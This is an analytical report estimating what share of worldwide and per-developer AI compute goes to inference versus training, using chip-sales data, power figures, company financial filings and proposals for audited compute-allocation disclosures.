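### Lasting dominance or lasting parity

Inference could dominate permanently if training stopped being worth expanding. Hao and Merrill's *A Theory of Training Profit-Optimal LLMs* (2026) models a monopoly that chooses its model's size, its training data and the number of tokens it sells. If compute is the limit, better hardware leads the company to train larger models on more data. If the company runs out of data, the best model size stops growing too, and the most profitable training budget falls as hardware gets cheaper. New customers then add inference but no training. Free open-weight models would strengthen this effect, because many companies could serve models without training any.

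Developers don't yet behave as if they had reached that point. Hao and Merrill find that recent growth in training spending would not maximise profit for a company short of data, and fits only the most permissive versions of their compute-limited case. Their model leaves out experiments and competition, which give companies further reasons to spend on development.

The case for parity depends on additional training continuing to improve AI systems. In another article, Epoch AI treats the output of AI systems as proportional to I × Tᶜ, where I is inference compute, T is training compute, and c is around 1 but very uncertain. It uses this formula to argue that doubling compute more than doubles output. The article doesn't calculate the best split, but the formula implies that a given amount of compute produces the most output when T/I = c, however large the total. Training and inference can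 then grow together by large factors, because substituting one for the other has to work only while their ratio stays within a certain range. Epoch expects even this to end eventually, since every token takes some minimum amount of computation.

Competition also encourages leading developers to balance training and inference. Amodei argues that a company would fall behind and lose its customers if it stopped training, but that it also needs revenue from serving them to pay for its next data centre. Because training has diminishing returns, he expects its share of compute to be substantial, "not 5%, not 95%".

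A developer can pay for its compute without using more than half of it for inference. Patel estimates that Anthropic earns up to $50 million a year per megawatt of inference, while a megawatt of compute usually costs $10 million to $15 million a year. At the upper revenue figure, a company could pay for all its compute by using 20% to 30% of its chips for inference, although it would still have to cover salaries and other costs.

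## What data on chips and electricity show about worldwide compute

A worldwide crossover depends on every company that runs AI chips, including many that publish nothing about how they use them. Chip makers report their sales, so analysts can estimate how much AI compute exists and how fast it is growing. Splitting that total between training and inference requires further assumptions, and plausible ones put the worldwide inference share between about 39% and about two-thirds.

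### Counting chips from sales

Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* is an open database covering the largest designers of AI chips, including Nvidia, Google, Amazon, AMD and Huawei. Most of them don't publish how many chips they ship, so Epoch AI usually estimates the number from financial data. Nvidia, whose chips provide over 60% of the world's AI computing power, reports its revenue from AI computing products every quarter. That revenue rose from $11.3 billion in the financial year ending in January 2023 to $102.3 billion two years later. Epoch AI uses Nvidia's comments to investors to split the revenue among chip models, then divides each model's share by an estimated price per chip.

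The estimate of how many chips Nvidia sold depends heavily on the assumed price. Epoch attributes about $126 billion of revenue to Nvidia's Hopper generation, which includes the H100. At $30,000 a chip, Nvidia would have sold 4.2 million of them, and at $25,000, 5 million. Epoch's model can be checked against figures from Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, who said in late 2025 that the company had shipped 4 million Hopper chips and 3 million of the newer Blackwell chips, excluding sales to China. The model gave 4.3 million and 2.54 million. A Blackwell chip counts as about 2.5 H100s, so the model's total for the two generations is about 7% lower than Huang's figures imply, which is a small error compared with the others in this section.

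The estimates for other companies rest on less evidence. Google designs its own chips (TPUs) and buys them through the chip company Broadcom. Epoch estimates how much Google pays Broadcom and divides that by a price per chip, calculated from production costs and Broadcom's profit margin. For Amazon it relies mainly on a company statement about one chip, and for Huawei on outside analysts. Most of Epoch's 90% ranges extend by a factor of about 1.5 on either side of the median.

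To add up different chips, Epoch compares their peak speeds on 8-bit numbers. The H100's 8-bit peak is 1,979 trillion operations per second, twice its 16-bit peak, and a Google TPUv7 counts as about 2.3 H100s. On this measure, companies had bought about 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025. Epoch doesn't subtract retired chips, but sales have grown so quickly that old chips make up little of the total.

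### Installation delays and growth

Some of those 20 million H100-equivalents were still in warehouses, in transit or waiting for power. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates the working fleet by assuming that chips start running a fixed time after they are sold. If the delay is three months, the fleet at the end of 2025 equals everything sold by the end of September, or about 16 million H100-equivalents. If the delay is six months, the fleet is about 12 million.

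There is little direct evidence about the delay between a chip's sale and its installation. CoreWeave, a company that rents out AI chips, said in May 2025 that installation took about three months, and by late 2025 it had cut this to "within weeks". The full delay could be longer, because chip makers may record a sale when they deliver to a server manufacturer, before the cloud company receives the chips. Problems with a new product can also delay installations across the industry, as overheating racks did for many of Nvidia's GB200 systems in early 2025.

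Using a single average delay can also give a wrong estimate of how many chips are running when some buyers install them much faster than others. In an extreme example from Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026), two-thirds of chips wait a year and the rest start almost immediately. If total sales grew from 6.7 million to 20 million H100-equivalents over that year, about 11 million would be running by its end. Applying a one-year delay to every chip would give only 6.7 million.

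The delay matters less for growth rates if it stays constant. Epoch estimates that the world's stock of AI compute tripled in 2025. The capacity that chip makers add each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from roughly sixfold in 2023. The stock can grow faster than additions for a while because it started small. Tripling to 20 million means adding about 13 million in 2025. If additions in 2026 are 2.5 times as large, the stock grows 2.7-fold to about 53 million. In later years, its growth rate moves closer to 2.5-fold.

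Epoch AI also found signs that additions are slowing further, but the slowdown is not statistically significant and may reflect a lull before Nvidia's next generation of chips, Rubin. Shipments can change a lot from one quarter to the next. For example, Epoch AI estimates that Broadcom's TPU shipments doubled between the second and third quarters of 2026, to 2 million H100-equivalents.

Inference compute must grow faster than the working fleet for its share to rise, and the chip data can't tell us whether it does.

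### Why chips and watts don't reveal use

Sales records show who bought a chip, but the buyer often isn't the user. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI, but most of them rent chips to other companies. OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the hardware they use. Epoch AI also assigns many chips to an "Other" category of owners, which it can't fully break down.

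Even a complete list of users wouldn't show how compute is split between training and inference, because companies move chips between the two and only they have a record of it.

Electricity data have the same limitation, but they help to check how much hardware exists. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* tracks individual sites, and by September 2026 it covered 86 sites with an estimated 44% of global AI compute. A site's power capacity limits how many chips it can run. If all 20 million H100-equivalents were actual H100s, each rated at 700 watts, the chips alone would need 14 gigawatts. Data centres typically need about twice the rated power of their chips, because servers, networks and cooling also use electricity, so the sites would need about 28 gigawatts. The true figure is lower because newer chips use less power for the same computing.

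Capacity also differs from the energy that chips consume. *Empirically-Calibrated H100 Node Power Models for Reducing Uncertainty* (Newkirk, Fernandez and colleagues, 2025) combines measurements from an eight-H100 server at Brookhaven National Laboratory with public data from larger systems. The servers' rated power was 10.2 kilowatts, but even the most demanding training jobs drew no more than 76% of that on average.

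This affects how we read any split between training and inference that is measured in energy. Suppose a company divides its servers equally between the two. If training servers draw 76% of their rated power and inference servers draw 50% (an illustrative figure), inference takes half of the chip-hours but only about 40% of the energy.

### How Epoch AI estimates OpenAI's compute

Epoch can't tell from chip sales who uses the chips, so it estimates the compute of five leading developers separately. OpenAI is the only one of the five that has disclosed its total power capacity over several years. It had 1.9 gigawatts at the end of 2025, and converting that figure into H100-equivalents takes several steps.

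Epoch thinks there is a 90% chance that OpenAI's figures cover only the computing equipment, rather than whole data centres, including cooling. If they cover whole data centres, the equipment's power is the stated figure divided by between 1.1 and 1.7. Epoch also allows for rounding and for errors in OpenAI's total. Its median estimate of the equipment's power at the end of 2025 is 1,950 megawatts, with a 90% range of 1,441 to 2,291.

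Epoch then has to guess which chips used that power. OpenAI rents mostly Nvidia chips on long contracts, so Epoch assumes that the chips OpenAI added each year were the same mix that Nvidia had sold to all customers a few months earlier. It divides the added power among chip types in proportion to the total power needed by the chips of each type sold. For example, if Nvidia sold a million H100s that need 1,500 watts each and a million older A100s that need 1,000 watts each, Epoch would assign H100s 60 of every 100 megawatts OpenAI added.

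Dividing each part of the power by the power needed per chip gives the number of chips. An H100 server needs 1,275 watts for each chip it contains, and a GB200 server needs 1,833. Other computing equipment adds about 14%, although Epoch's range is 0% to 35%. With that addition, an H100 takes about 1,450 watts and a GB200 about 2,090, but the GB200 has 2.53 times the H100's rated speed. OpenAI's 1.9 gigawatts would provide 1.3 million H100-equivalents if every chip were an H100, and 2.3 million if every chip were a GB200. Epoch's estimated mix of chips gives 1.74 million, with a 90% range of 1.25 million to 2.19 million.

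Epoch checked the estimates from power against OpenAI's reported cloud spending of $6.8 billion in 2024 and $16.3 billion in 2025. It estimated the rate of spending at the end of each year and divided it by rental prices. For the end of 2025, this gives 1.64 million H100-equivalents, very close to the estimate from power. The estimates for the end of 2024 are further apart, at 506,000 from spending and 384,000 from power. Epoch prefers the power figures because estimating a year-end rate from annual spending is uncertain when spending is growing so fast.

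The total probably leaves out the chips Microsoft uses to run OpenAI's models in its own products. Including them might raise it by up to 25%. The total also measures the capacity available to OpenAI, including any idle chips.

### Five developers and the rest of the world

Epoch had less to go on for the other four developers.

| Developer | H100-equivalents, end of 2025 (median) | 90% range | Main evidence |
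|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25 to 2.19 million | Its own power disclosures |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01 to 2.55 million | Google's chip purchases and a guess at DeepMind's share |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84 to 1.72 million | A leaked OpenAI memo estimating Anthropic's power capacity |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61 to 1.64 million | Meta's chip purchases and a guess at the laboratory's share |
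| SpaceXAI | 0.62 million | 0.55 to 0.70 million | Data centres near Memphis, Tennessee |

The DeepMind estimate shows how much Epoch has to guess. Epoch starts with about 5 million H100-equivalents owned by Google and assumes that 69% were running. Google's finance chief has said that around half of the company's machine-learning compute went to its cloud business in 2025, but did not say whether she meant power, money or computing capacity. Epoch guesses that DeepMind's research and models used 35% of the cloud half and 57% of the other half, or 46% overall. It considers anything from a third to two-thirds plausible.

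The five medians add up to about 6.1 million H100-equivalents, which is 31% of all the chips sold and 38% of a working fleet of 16 million. A longer installation delay would shrink the working fleet to 12 million and raise the share to 51%, but it would also mean fewer working chips at Google and Meta. Correcting for that lowers the five developers' total to about 5.6 million, or 47% of the smaller fleet. With either delay, the estimates support Epoch AI's conclusion that these developers probably used less than half of the world's AI compute, though only narrowly with the longer one.

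It's much harder to say how the other chips were used. Epoch suggests that smaller language model developers use some of them, and that other companies use some to run open-weight models. Image and video generation, biology and robotics also need AI chips.

Recommender systems, which choose the posts and advertisements that people see, are probably among the largest uses of AI compute. Meta's recommenders run on large models related to those behind chatbots, and Meta trains them on thousands of chips. Industry commentators said on a podcast in mid-2025 that recommenders used 50% to 60% of Meta's AI chips. The research firm SemiAnalysis attributes about half of the capacity Meta added that year to its frontier AI lab, which would leave about half for other work.

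By Epoch's median estimates, Google and Meta had working chips equivalent to about 2.7 million H100s that their leading AI laboratories didn't use. Google was renting some of its chips to outside customers, including Anthropic, whose use is already in the table. So the two companies account for at most about a quarter of the 10 million H100-equivalents that the five developers weren't using.

### A bound on the worldwide inference share

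We can still work out how much the unknown part matters. Suppose that the five developers hold 45% of the world's working AI compute, which is near the top of the range that Epoch's estimates suggest. Let L be the share of their compute that goes to inference, and R the same share for everyone else. Then

worldwide inference share = 0.45 × L + 0.55 × R

OpenAI's 2025 compute, the best-documented case, was split roughly evenly between development and inference. If all five developers split theirs evenly, inference makes up 39% of worldwide compute when R is 30%, 50% when R is 50%, and 66.5% when R is 80%. The table also shows results for splits that moderately favor development or inference.

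| Inference share at the five developers | Rest of the world at 30% | Rest at 50% | Rest at 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 34.5% | 45.5% | 62% |
| 50% | 39% | 50% | 66.5% |
| 60% | 43.5% | 54.5% | 71% |

The middle row alone runs from 39% to 66.5%, so the worldwide crossover could still be some way off or could have happened years ago. Inference would take about eight years to move across that range if it outgrew training by as much as in S&P Global's revenue forecast. If we assume nothing about the rest of the world, an even split between training and inference at the five developers allows any worldwide inference share from 22.5% to 77.5%.

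Better information about the leading developers would therefore improve the worldwide estimate less than better information about everyone else. An error of ten percentage points in the leading developers' inference share changes the worldwide share by 4.5 points, while the same error for everyone else changes it by 5.5 points. The error for everyone else is also likely to be much larger.

The mix of companies in the remainder largely determines R. Companies that only serve open-weight models use nearly all of their chips for inference, while a young developer with few customers may use most of its chips for training. Suppose that recommender systems use 40% of the remaining compute, half of it for inference; companies serving open-weight models use 30%, all of it for inference; and smaller developers use the last 30%, with 30% of that going to inference. R is then 59% and the worldwide inference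 share is 55%. If the smaller developers instead used 50% of the remaining compute and the open-weight companies used 10%, R would be 45% and the worldwide inference share would be 47%.

This uncertainty may shrink as the leading developers grow. In an illustration by Epoch, two developers that start with 20% of the world's compute and grow a third faster than the world total would hold about 80% of it within five years. How they divide their chips between training and inference would then largely determine the worldwide split.

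### What Google and Facebook measured before ChatGPT

A few companies have directly stated the split between training and inference. The most careful public measurement comes from Google. *Good News About the Carbon Footprint of Machine Learning Training* (Patterson, 2022) reported that inference used three-fifths of Google's machine-learning energy and training used two-fifths in each year from 2019 to 2021.

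*The Carbon Footprint of Machine Learning Training Will Plateau, Then Shrink* (Patterson, Gonzalez and colleagues, 2022) explains how Google got these numbers. For one week each April, the researchers measured the energy used by all the TPUs and graphics chips in Google's data centres, along with their servers, networks and cooling. Google could tell which jobs on those chips were training and which were inference. Google also ran some inference on ordinary processors, so the researchers measured the processor time used by inference software libraries and converted it into energy. The totals included research and testing as well as finished products.

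The ordinary processors make the 60% figure slightly doubtful. Some of the libraries also served programs unrelated to machine learning, and the researchers thought their totals were probably too high. Google did no significant training on these processors alone, so any overcount would inflate inference's share. The processors are also less efficient at this kind of arithmetic, so inference's share of FLOP was probably lower than its share of energy.

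Google's workload was also very different then. Training GLaM, one of its largest language models of the period, took about 0.004% as much energy as the company used in a year. All of Google's machine-learning training took 4% to 6%, so GLaM's final run accounted for about a thousandth of the training energy. Google was training a great many small models for search, translation and advertising, so its figures from that period don't show how it divides its compute between training and inference today.

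At about the same time, *Sustainable AI* (Wu, Raghavendra and colleagues, 2021) reported that Facebook, now Meta, devoted roughly 10% of the power capacity of its AI equipment to experiments, 20% to training and 70% to inference. These shares measure the equipment set aside for each purpose, whether or not it was busy.

For individual Facebook models, inference's share of carbon emissions was lower than its 70% share of capacity. Training and inference produced about equal emissions for recommendation models, and inference produced 65% for a translation model. The six models compared accounted for the vast majority of Facebook's inference computing, so we might expect their average to be closer to 70%. Part of the difference could come from servers that Facebook needed at busy times but left partly idle at others.

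Wu and colleagues also reported that Facebook's training capacity grew 2.9-fold over a year and a half, while its much larger inference capacity grew 2.5-fold, so training's share was rising.

If these two companies were typical, inference used more compute than training several years before the earliest published crossover date. The growth of very large training runs may then have pushed inference back below half of total compute, at least at some companies. If so, inference first overtook training before ChatGPT existed, and forecasters are asking when it will do so again.

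### Nvidia's revenue and CoreWeave's customers

In February 2024 Nvidia's finance chief, Colette Kress, told investors that the company estimated inference had accounted for about 40% of its data centre revenue over the previous year. Nvidia knows what it sold and to whom, but its customers decide what to run on the chips.

The 40% is also a share of one year's sales, not of all the chips in use. Nvidia's data centre revenue includes networking equipment, which has made up about 15% to 20% of the total in recent years, and excludes Google's TPUs and Amazon's chips. The figure is reasonable evidence that Nvidia's customers were buying more for training than for inference in 2023, but it does not measure inference's share of worldwide compute in any year.

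Cloud providers are closer to the use of the chips, but each sees only its own customers. At CoreWeave, a single customer provided 72% of revenue in 2025, and Epoch AI is almost certain that it was Microsoft. In early 2026 that customer provided 45% and another, almost certainly OpenAI, provided 20%. The split between training and inference in CoreWeave's fleet therefore depends mainly on what two companies run there. If one of them moved a large training job to another provider, CoreWeave's inference share would rise even if the worldwide share stayed the same.

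### The claim that inference takes 80 to 90%

The highest figures in circulation for inference's share are 80% to 90%. The United Nations University gave this range in 2026 for inference's share of AI's energy use, but the range has been in use since 2019, when it referred to a different quantity.

*Carbon Emissions and Large Neural Network Training* (2021) attributes the range to Nvidia, citing a 2019 article by Leopold, and applies it to the "ML workload". The paper uses it to support the claim that most companies use more energy running models than training them. Its example in which inference takes 90% of the energy is hypothetical. *Great Power, Great Responsibility* (2022) cites the same article and another from 2019 for estimates by Nvidia and Amazon that inference makes up 80% or more of "computational demand". The figure has therefore been applied to workload, computational demand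 and energy, which may not divide between training and inference in the same way. Neither paper describes how Nvidia or Amazon made their estimates, and both companies had designed chips specifically for inference.

Google's measurements from the same period give inference a much lower share of energy use, 60%. At that share, inference uses 1.5 times as much energy as training, compared with nine times as much at 90%. Google is only one company, but it measured its own chips and explained how.

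An inference share of 80% is also hard to reconcile with what we know about the leading developers. If they hold 45% of the world's compute and use half of it for inference, inference can't exceed 77.5% of worldwide capacity, even if nobody else trains anything. If they hold only 38% and still use half for inference, everyone else would have to use 98% of their chips for inference to reach 80%.

Inference's share of energy can be higher than its share of computing capacity, but probably not by enough to reach 80%. Suppose that inference uses 66.5% of the world's chips, the highest result in the table above for an even split at the leading developers. For it to use 80% of the energy, each inference chip would have to draw about twice as much power as each training chip. Newkirk and colleagues found that demanding training jobs draw up to 76% of a server's rated power, so similar servers running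 inference would have to exceed their rated maximum. The 80% figure could still be right if training chips were idle much of the time, or if it included a lot of inference on ordinary processors, which Epoch's chip totals leave out.

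## What AI developers disclose about how they divide their compute

Few AI developers publish how they divide their compute between training and inference, so most of what outsiders know comes from financial accounts. MiniMax and Z.ai published their accounts to list their shares, journalists obtained OpenAI's, and Anthropic filed its accounts with the US Securities and Exchange Commission in October 2026. The accounts record money rather than compute and use each company's own categories, so estimating the share of compute used for inference takes some guesswork.

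### Splits by company and year

Epoch AI compiled most of the 2025 figures in the table below from listing documents and press reports. In a separate article, it reports that OpenAI split its 2025 compute roughly evenly between development and inference. In *OpenAI Losses Increased Nearly 8X in 2025, With Spending Hitting $34 Billion*, Zitron reports OpenAI's payments to Microsoft using leaked audited accounts, which the Financial Times independently verified.

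| Developer and period | Inference | Development | Inference share | Kind of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2024 | $1.8 billion | about $5 billion | 26% | Leaked; development partly inferred |
| OpenAI, 2025 | about half | about half | about 50% | Inferred from reported figures |
| OpenAI, 2025, payments to Microsoft only | $6.0 billion | $10.6 billion | 36% | Audited, then leaked |
| Anthropic, 2025 | $2.7 billion | $4.1 billion | 40% | Development leaked; inference inferred from a leaked gross margin |
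| MiniMax, January to September 2025 | $38 million | $142 million | 21% | Company-stated, in its listing document |
| Z.ai, January to June 2025 | $9 million | $183 million | 5% | Company-stated, in its listing document |
| Anthropic, January to September 2026 | $18.8 billion for both | | unknown | Company-stated, in its stock market filing |

Development takes about half or more of compute spending in every row that gives a split. But OpenAI and Anthropic had only about 48% of the chips that Epoch AI attributes to the five leading developers at the end of 2025. The other three developers belong to Google, Meta and SpaceX, whose accounts cover many other businesses.

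The low inference shares at MiniMax and Z.ai mostly reflect how little they were selling. MiniMax spent $142 million on development compute and had $53 million in revenue, while Z.ai spent $183 million and had $27 million in revenue. Both also publish model weights, and their accounts leave out the inference that other companies run on those models.

The period covered by MiniMax's development spending is slightly uncertain, because Denain and Wu attribute almost the same sum, $141 million, to twelve months instead of nine. If the true nine-month figure is three-quarters as large, MiniMax's inference share rises to 26%, still far below half.

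### OpenAI's 2025 accounts

OpenAI's audited accounts for 2025 show $7.5 billion in cost of revenue and $19.18 billion in research and development spending. Cost of revenue is what a company spends to deliver the products it sells, which at an AI company is mostly inference. Research and development spending includes researchers' pay as well as compute, so comparing the two figures would understate inference's share of compute.

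Comparing inference spending with total compute spending gives a better estimate of inference's share. OpenAI reportedly spent $16.3 billion on cloud computing that year. If its entire cost of revenue was inference, inference made up 46% of that spending. Sacra, which researches technology companies, gives a higher inference cost of $8.4 billion, which would make the share 52%.

OpenAI's payments to Microsoft point to a lower inference share. The company paid Microsoft $10.59 billion for research and development, which Zitron thinks most likely means training models, and $6.05 billion under cost of revenue. If the first payment was all for development compute and total compute spending was $16.3 billion, inference accounted for at most $5.7 billion, or 35%. Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up* puts Microsoft's share of OpenAI's cost of revenue at about 81%, so other suppliers can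 have provided at most about $1.5 billion of inference under that heading.

These figures are inconsistent. Including some smaller charges, OpenAI's payments to Microsoft came to $17.2 billion, more than the $16.3 billion it reportedly spent on cloud services from all suppliers. Some of the payments may have covered things other than compute, or the $16.3 billion may be too low. Adding Sacra's inference figure to Microsoft's research charge gives a total of $19 billion and an inference share of 44%. OpenAI's inference share in 2025 was probably between 35% and 52%, and an even split is near the top of that range.

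The growth gap depends heavily on which end of the 2025 range is right. A rise from 26% in 2024 to 50% in 2025 implies a gap of about 1.0, seven times the gap in S&P Global's forecast, while a rise to 35% implies about 0.4.

Inference's share may also have fallen since then. Sacra reports a projection that OpenAI will spend $14.1 billion on inference in 2026, and Epoch AI reports that OpenAI has committed about $50 billion to compute for the year, roughly triple its 2025 budget. These figures would put inference at 28% of compute spending. The projection is probably out of date, because it implies that inference spending will grow only 1.7-fold, while OpenAI's revenue has been growing about threefold a year. But even if inference spending also tripled, it would reach only half of the $50 billion.

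### Working back from the gross margin

A company's gross margin is the share of its revenue left after subtracting the cost of revenue. If inference makes up the whole cost of revenue, then

inference spending = revenue × (1 − gross margin)

The Information reported that in December 2025 Anthropic was projecting revenue of $4.5 billion for the year and a gross margin of 40%. The formula gives 4.5 × 0.6, or $2.7 billion spent on inference. The same report put Anthropic's spending on training at $4.1 billion, which Epoch AI takes to be all of its development compute. Inference is then 40% of total compute spending. Epoch AI calls these estimates "somewhat speculative" because the accounting behind the second-hand figures is unclear.

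Moderate errors in the margin don't change the result much. A margin of 30% would raise the inference share to 43%, and a margin of 50% would lower it to 35%. Inference would have had to cost 91% of revenue to match the $4.1 billion spent on training.

Anthropic's later filing partly supports the leaked figures. Its 2025 revenue was $4.585 billion, close to the projection. It spent $4.381 billion on compute and infrastructure in the first nine months, so the leaked total of $6.8 billion leaves about $2.4 billion for the last quarter. That is between the average of $1.5 billion for the first three quarters and the roughly $3.4 billion spent in the quarter that followed. The leaked total therefore looks right, but these figures don't show how the spending was split between training and inference.

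The bigger risk is that cost of revenue isn't the same as inference spending. In 2024 OpenAI's audited cost of revenue was $2.65 billion, but it had projected only $1.8 billion for inference in documents shown to investors. The difference could be payment fees, customer support or other costs of sales, or inference may have cost more than projected. In 2025 cost of revenue seems to understate inference instead. Sacra's $8.4 billion figure for inference is $0.9 billion more than the entire audited cost of revenue, so if both figures are right, OpenAI recorded some inference under another heading.

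Published margins can also differ. Sacra puts OpenAI's gross margin at 33%, so the formula gives an inference cost of $8.8 billion. The audited accounts imply a margin of 43%, which lowers the inference cost to $7.5 billion.

### Anthropic's 2026 filing

On 26 October, Anthropic filed its *Form S-1* (2026), the registration statement a company must file before selling shares to the American public. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026) reports that Anthropic spent $8.945 billion on compute and infrastructure in the first half of the year, compared with revenue of $16.286 billion. An amendment on 2 November added the third quarter, in which Anthropic spent another $9.863 billion on compute and infrastructure.

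Sacra's *Anthropic*, an analysis of the filing and its amendment, gives compute and infrastructure as a single line. Sacra warns that this line includes spending beyond serving customers, so comparing it with revenue doesn't establish a gross margin. Sacra would presumably have used a separate figure for serving if it had one, which is good evidence that the accounts don't separate serving from development. The filing is very long, however, and may contain a partial breakdown elsewhere.

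We can still work out a maximum for serving costs as a share of revenue in each quarter, because serving customers can't have cost more than all compute and infrastructure together. Sacra reports that second-quarter revenue was 2.08 times compute and infrastructure expense, which lets us divide the first-half total between the two quarters. The last column assumes, for illustration, that serving costs 30% of revenue.

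| Quarter of 2026 | Revenue | Compute and infrastructure | Maximum cost of serving, as share of revenue | Serving's share of compute spending, if it costs 30% of revenue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | $4.7 billion | $3.4 billion | 72% | 42% |
| Second | $11.6 billion | $5.6 billion | 48% | 62% |
| Third | $17.0 billion | $9.9 billion | 58% | 52% |

Anthropic's 2025 margin no longer applies. If serving its models still cost 60% of revenue, it would have cost $6.9 billion in the second quarter, more than the company spent on all its compute and infrastructure.

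Serving took more than half of Anthropic's compute spending in the third quarter if it cost more than about 29% of revenue. Dylan Patel's estimates of revenue and cost per megawatt would put serving at 20% to 30% of revenue, or 34% to 52% of compute spending. Both shares would be higher if Anthropic earns less per megawatt than his maximum estimate. If Anthropic spent at least as much on development as in an average quarter of 2025, about $1 billion, serving took at most 90% of compute spending. These limits are too wide to show whether Anthropic has passed the crossover.

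The last column of the table also shows how much the split can change within a year. If the cost of serving per dollar of revenue is held constant, serving rises above half of compute spending in the second quarter, then falls back almost to half because Anthropic's compute spending grew faster than its revenue over the summer. In reality, this ratio changes too. Anthropic estimated that price cuts reduced its revenue by about $600 million between the second and third quarters, and a price cut raises the cost of serving as a share of revenue even if customers use the same amount of compute.

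Anthropic attributed its lower third-quarter margin mainly to $5 billion of short-term compute, which cost more than its usual supply. If it served customers with all of that compute and no other, serving accounted for 51% of its compute spending. If those short-term chips also cost twice as much per hour as the others, serving accounted for only 34% of its chip-hours.

### Cloud partners and free users

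Anthropic sells its Claude models directly and through Amazon, Google and Microsoft. A sale through a partner can look different in the accounts from a direct sale, even though the chips do the same work.

Suppose a customer pays $100 for work that takes $30 of chip time. If the developer sells directly and rents the chips itself, its accounts show $100 of revenue and $30 of inference costs. If a cloud partner makes the sale, runs the model on its own chips and passes on $50, the developer may record $50 of revenue and no inference costs. It may instead record the full $100 as revenue and the $50 kept by the partner as a cost. The gross-margin method would then give $50 of inference costs, although the chip time cost only $30.

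A company can also record the cost of serving free users as marketing rather than inference, because free use attracts paying customers. OpenAI's sales and marketing expense rose from $1.11 billion in 2024 to $5.73 billion in 2025, and $527 million of the 2025 total went to Microsoft. Microsoft is OpenAI's main compute supplier, so that money may have paid for some free use of ChatGPT, but Zitron's account of the documents doesn't explain the charge. Counting all of it as inference would raise inference's share of Microsoft's charges from 36% to 38%.

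The method also misses inference that a company runs for its own staff, which would normally be counted as research or general expenses. A figure for serving customers therefore understates inference compute at a company whose researchers use AI agents heavily.

### Idle chips and chips with two uses

Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, points out that Anthropic is committed to paying for compute, while its customers can leave at any time. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, put the commitments at roughly $800 billion, and the amendment a week later raised the total to $895.4 billion, including some agreements made after September. Of this, $69.8 billion is due within twelve months of 30 September. At its third-quarter rate, Anthropic would spend about $39 billion on compute in a year, so it is paying for a large increase in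 capacity before it knows how much customers will use. Contracts with customers guaranteed only $13.8 billion of future revenue.

If customers use less compute than Anthropic expects, the spare chips will either run research or sit idle. The company's accounts would still include the rent for idle chips, and it would have to assign that rent to some category of spending. Suppose a company uses 45% of its chips for customers and 45% for development, and keeps 10% free for busy periods. Its inference share is 50% counting only the chips in use, but 55% if its accountants treat the spare chips as a cost of serving customers.

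Companies can also use the same chips for customers during the day and development at night. If customers need 60% of a fleet for twelve hours a day and 30% for the other twelve, and development always uses the rest, inference takes 45% of the chip-hours. But if the company rented 60% of its chips for its products and records their full cost as inference, the inference share in its accounts will be 60%. A worldwide estimate of the crossover date based on such accounts could be years too early, and the error could be detected only with hourly records of what each chip ran.

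### Anthropic's July 2026 snapshot

Anthropic has published some figures of this kind, for a different purpose. In September 2026 its chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on leading developers to coordinate a slowdown. A few days later the company released *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, which proposes tracking how much AI research AI systems do, how well people oversee AI agents, and how companies allocate compute. Anthropic says it included compute because it is "among the most verifiable inputs to the AI R&D process" (quoted in Wheatley, 2026, *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development*).

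According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026), safety work used about 6% of Anthropic's AI research and development compute from 13 to 20 July 2026, and AI-driven research used about 12%. These shares can't safely be added, because an AI agent doing safety research might count towards both. Anthropic also cautioned that safety research usually needs less compute than training a leading model, as 凤凰网's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026) reports, so the 6% doesn't measure how much effort goes into safety.

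We can't calculate the inference share from either percentage, because both are fractions of development compute, which excludes the compute used to serve customers. To convert them to shares of total compute, we would already need to know how much of the total went to development. For example, AI-driven research took about 7% of Anthropic's total compute if development took 60%, as the 2025 figures suggest, but under 4% if development took 30%.

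The 12% does help to show how much it matters whether research agents count as inference or as research. If that entire 12% of development compute is inference, a company that uses 45% of its compute for customers and 55% for development has an inference share of about 52%. Any company that uses between 43% and 50% of its compute for customers would be short of the crossover by Anthropic's categories but past it by the kind of computation. Some of the 12% may be experiments that agents launched, which would narrow this range.

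A single week may also be unrepresentative, because a large training run that started or ended that week would change development compute and therefore both percentages.

### Proposals for audited reports

Some researchers want companies to publish the full split of their compute and let auditors check it. In *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, Lifland (2026) proposes regular reports that separate compute for AI research, safety research and inference for outside customers. He wants the reports mainly so that governments or companies could enforce limits on AI research, but they would also provide much of the evidence that crossover estimates lack.

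Lifland explains that auditors would need to establish that the chips they can see do what the company claims and that the company has no others. Hidden chips could also distort estimates of when inference overtakes training. If a company hid a tenth of its compute, used all of that tenth for development, and reported an even split of the rest between development and inference, its true inference share would be 45% rather than the reported 50%.

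*Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) describes how AI companies could report how they divide their compute. Each company would log every job's chip-hours, chip type, time and user, plus the model and number of tokens for inference jobs. It would convert the chip-hours into a common unit such as H100-equivalents, classify the jobs, and publish the totals, perhaps every two weeks. The percentages below come from the paper's made-up example of a report.

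| Category | Share in the example | How it counts towards the crossover |
|---|---|---|
| Serving customers | 21% | Inference |
| Classifiers that check for misuse | 4% | Inference |
| Research that improves capabilities | 64% | Mostly development, but includes in-house AI agents |
| Other research | 4% | Mixed |
| Idle chips | 7% | Neither |

In this example, inference takes at least 25% of all compute, or 27% of the compute in use. The true share would be higher, because the published totals put in-house inference under research. A separate total for in-house inference wouldn't be enough to find the true share, because Dean and Larsen's definition includes the attempts that models generate during reinforcement learning, which count as development here. The public report wouldn't list these attempts separately, although they could be identified in the underlying log.

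The 21% for serving customers includes two percentage points for traffic that the company later uses to train models. That compute is inference when it runs but later contributes to development, so it needs a separate rule to avoid double counting.

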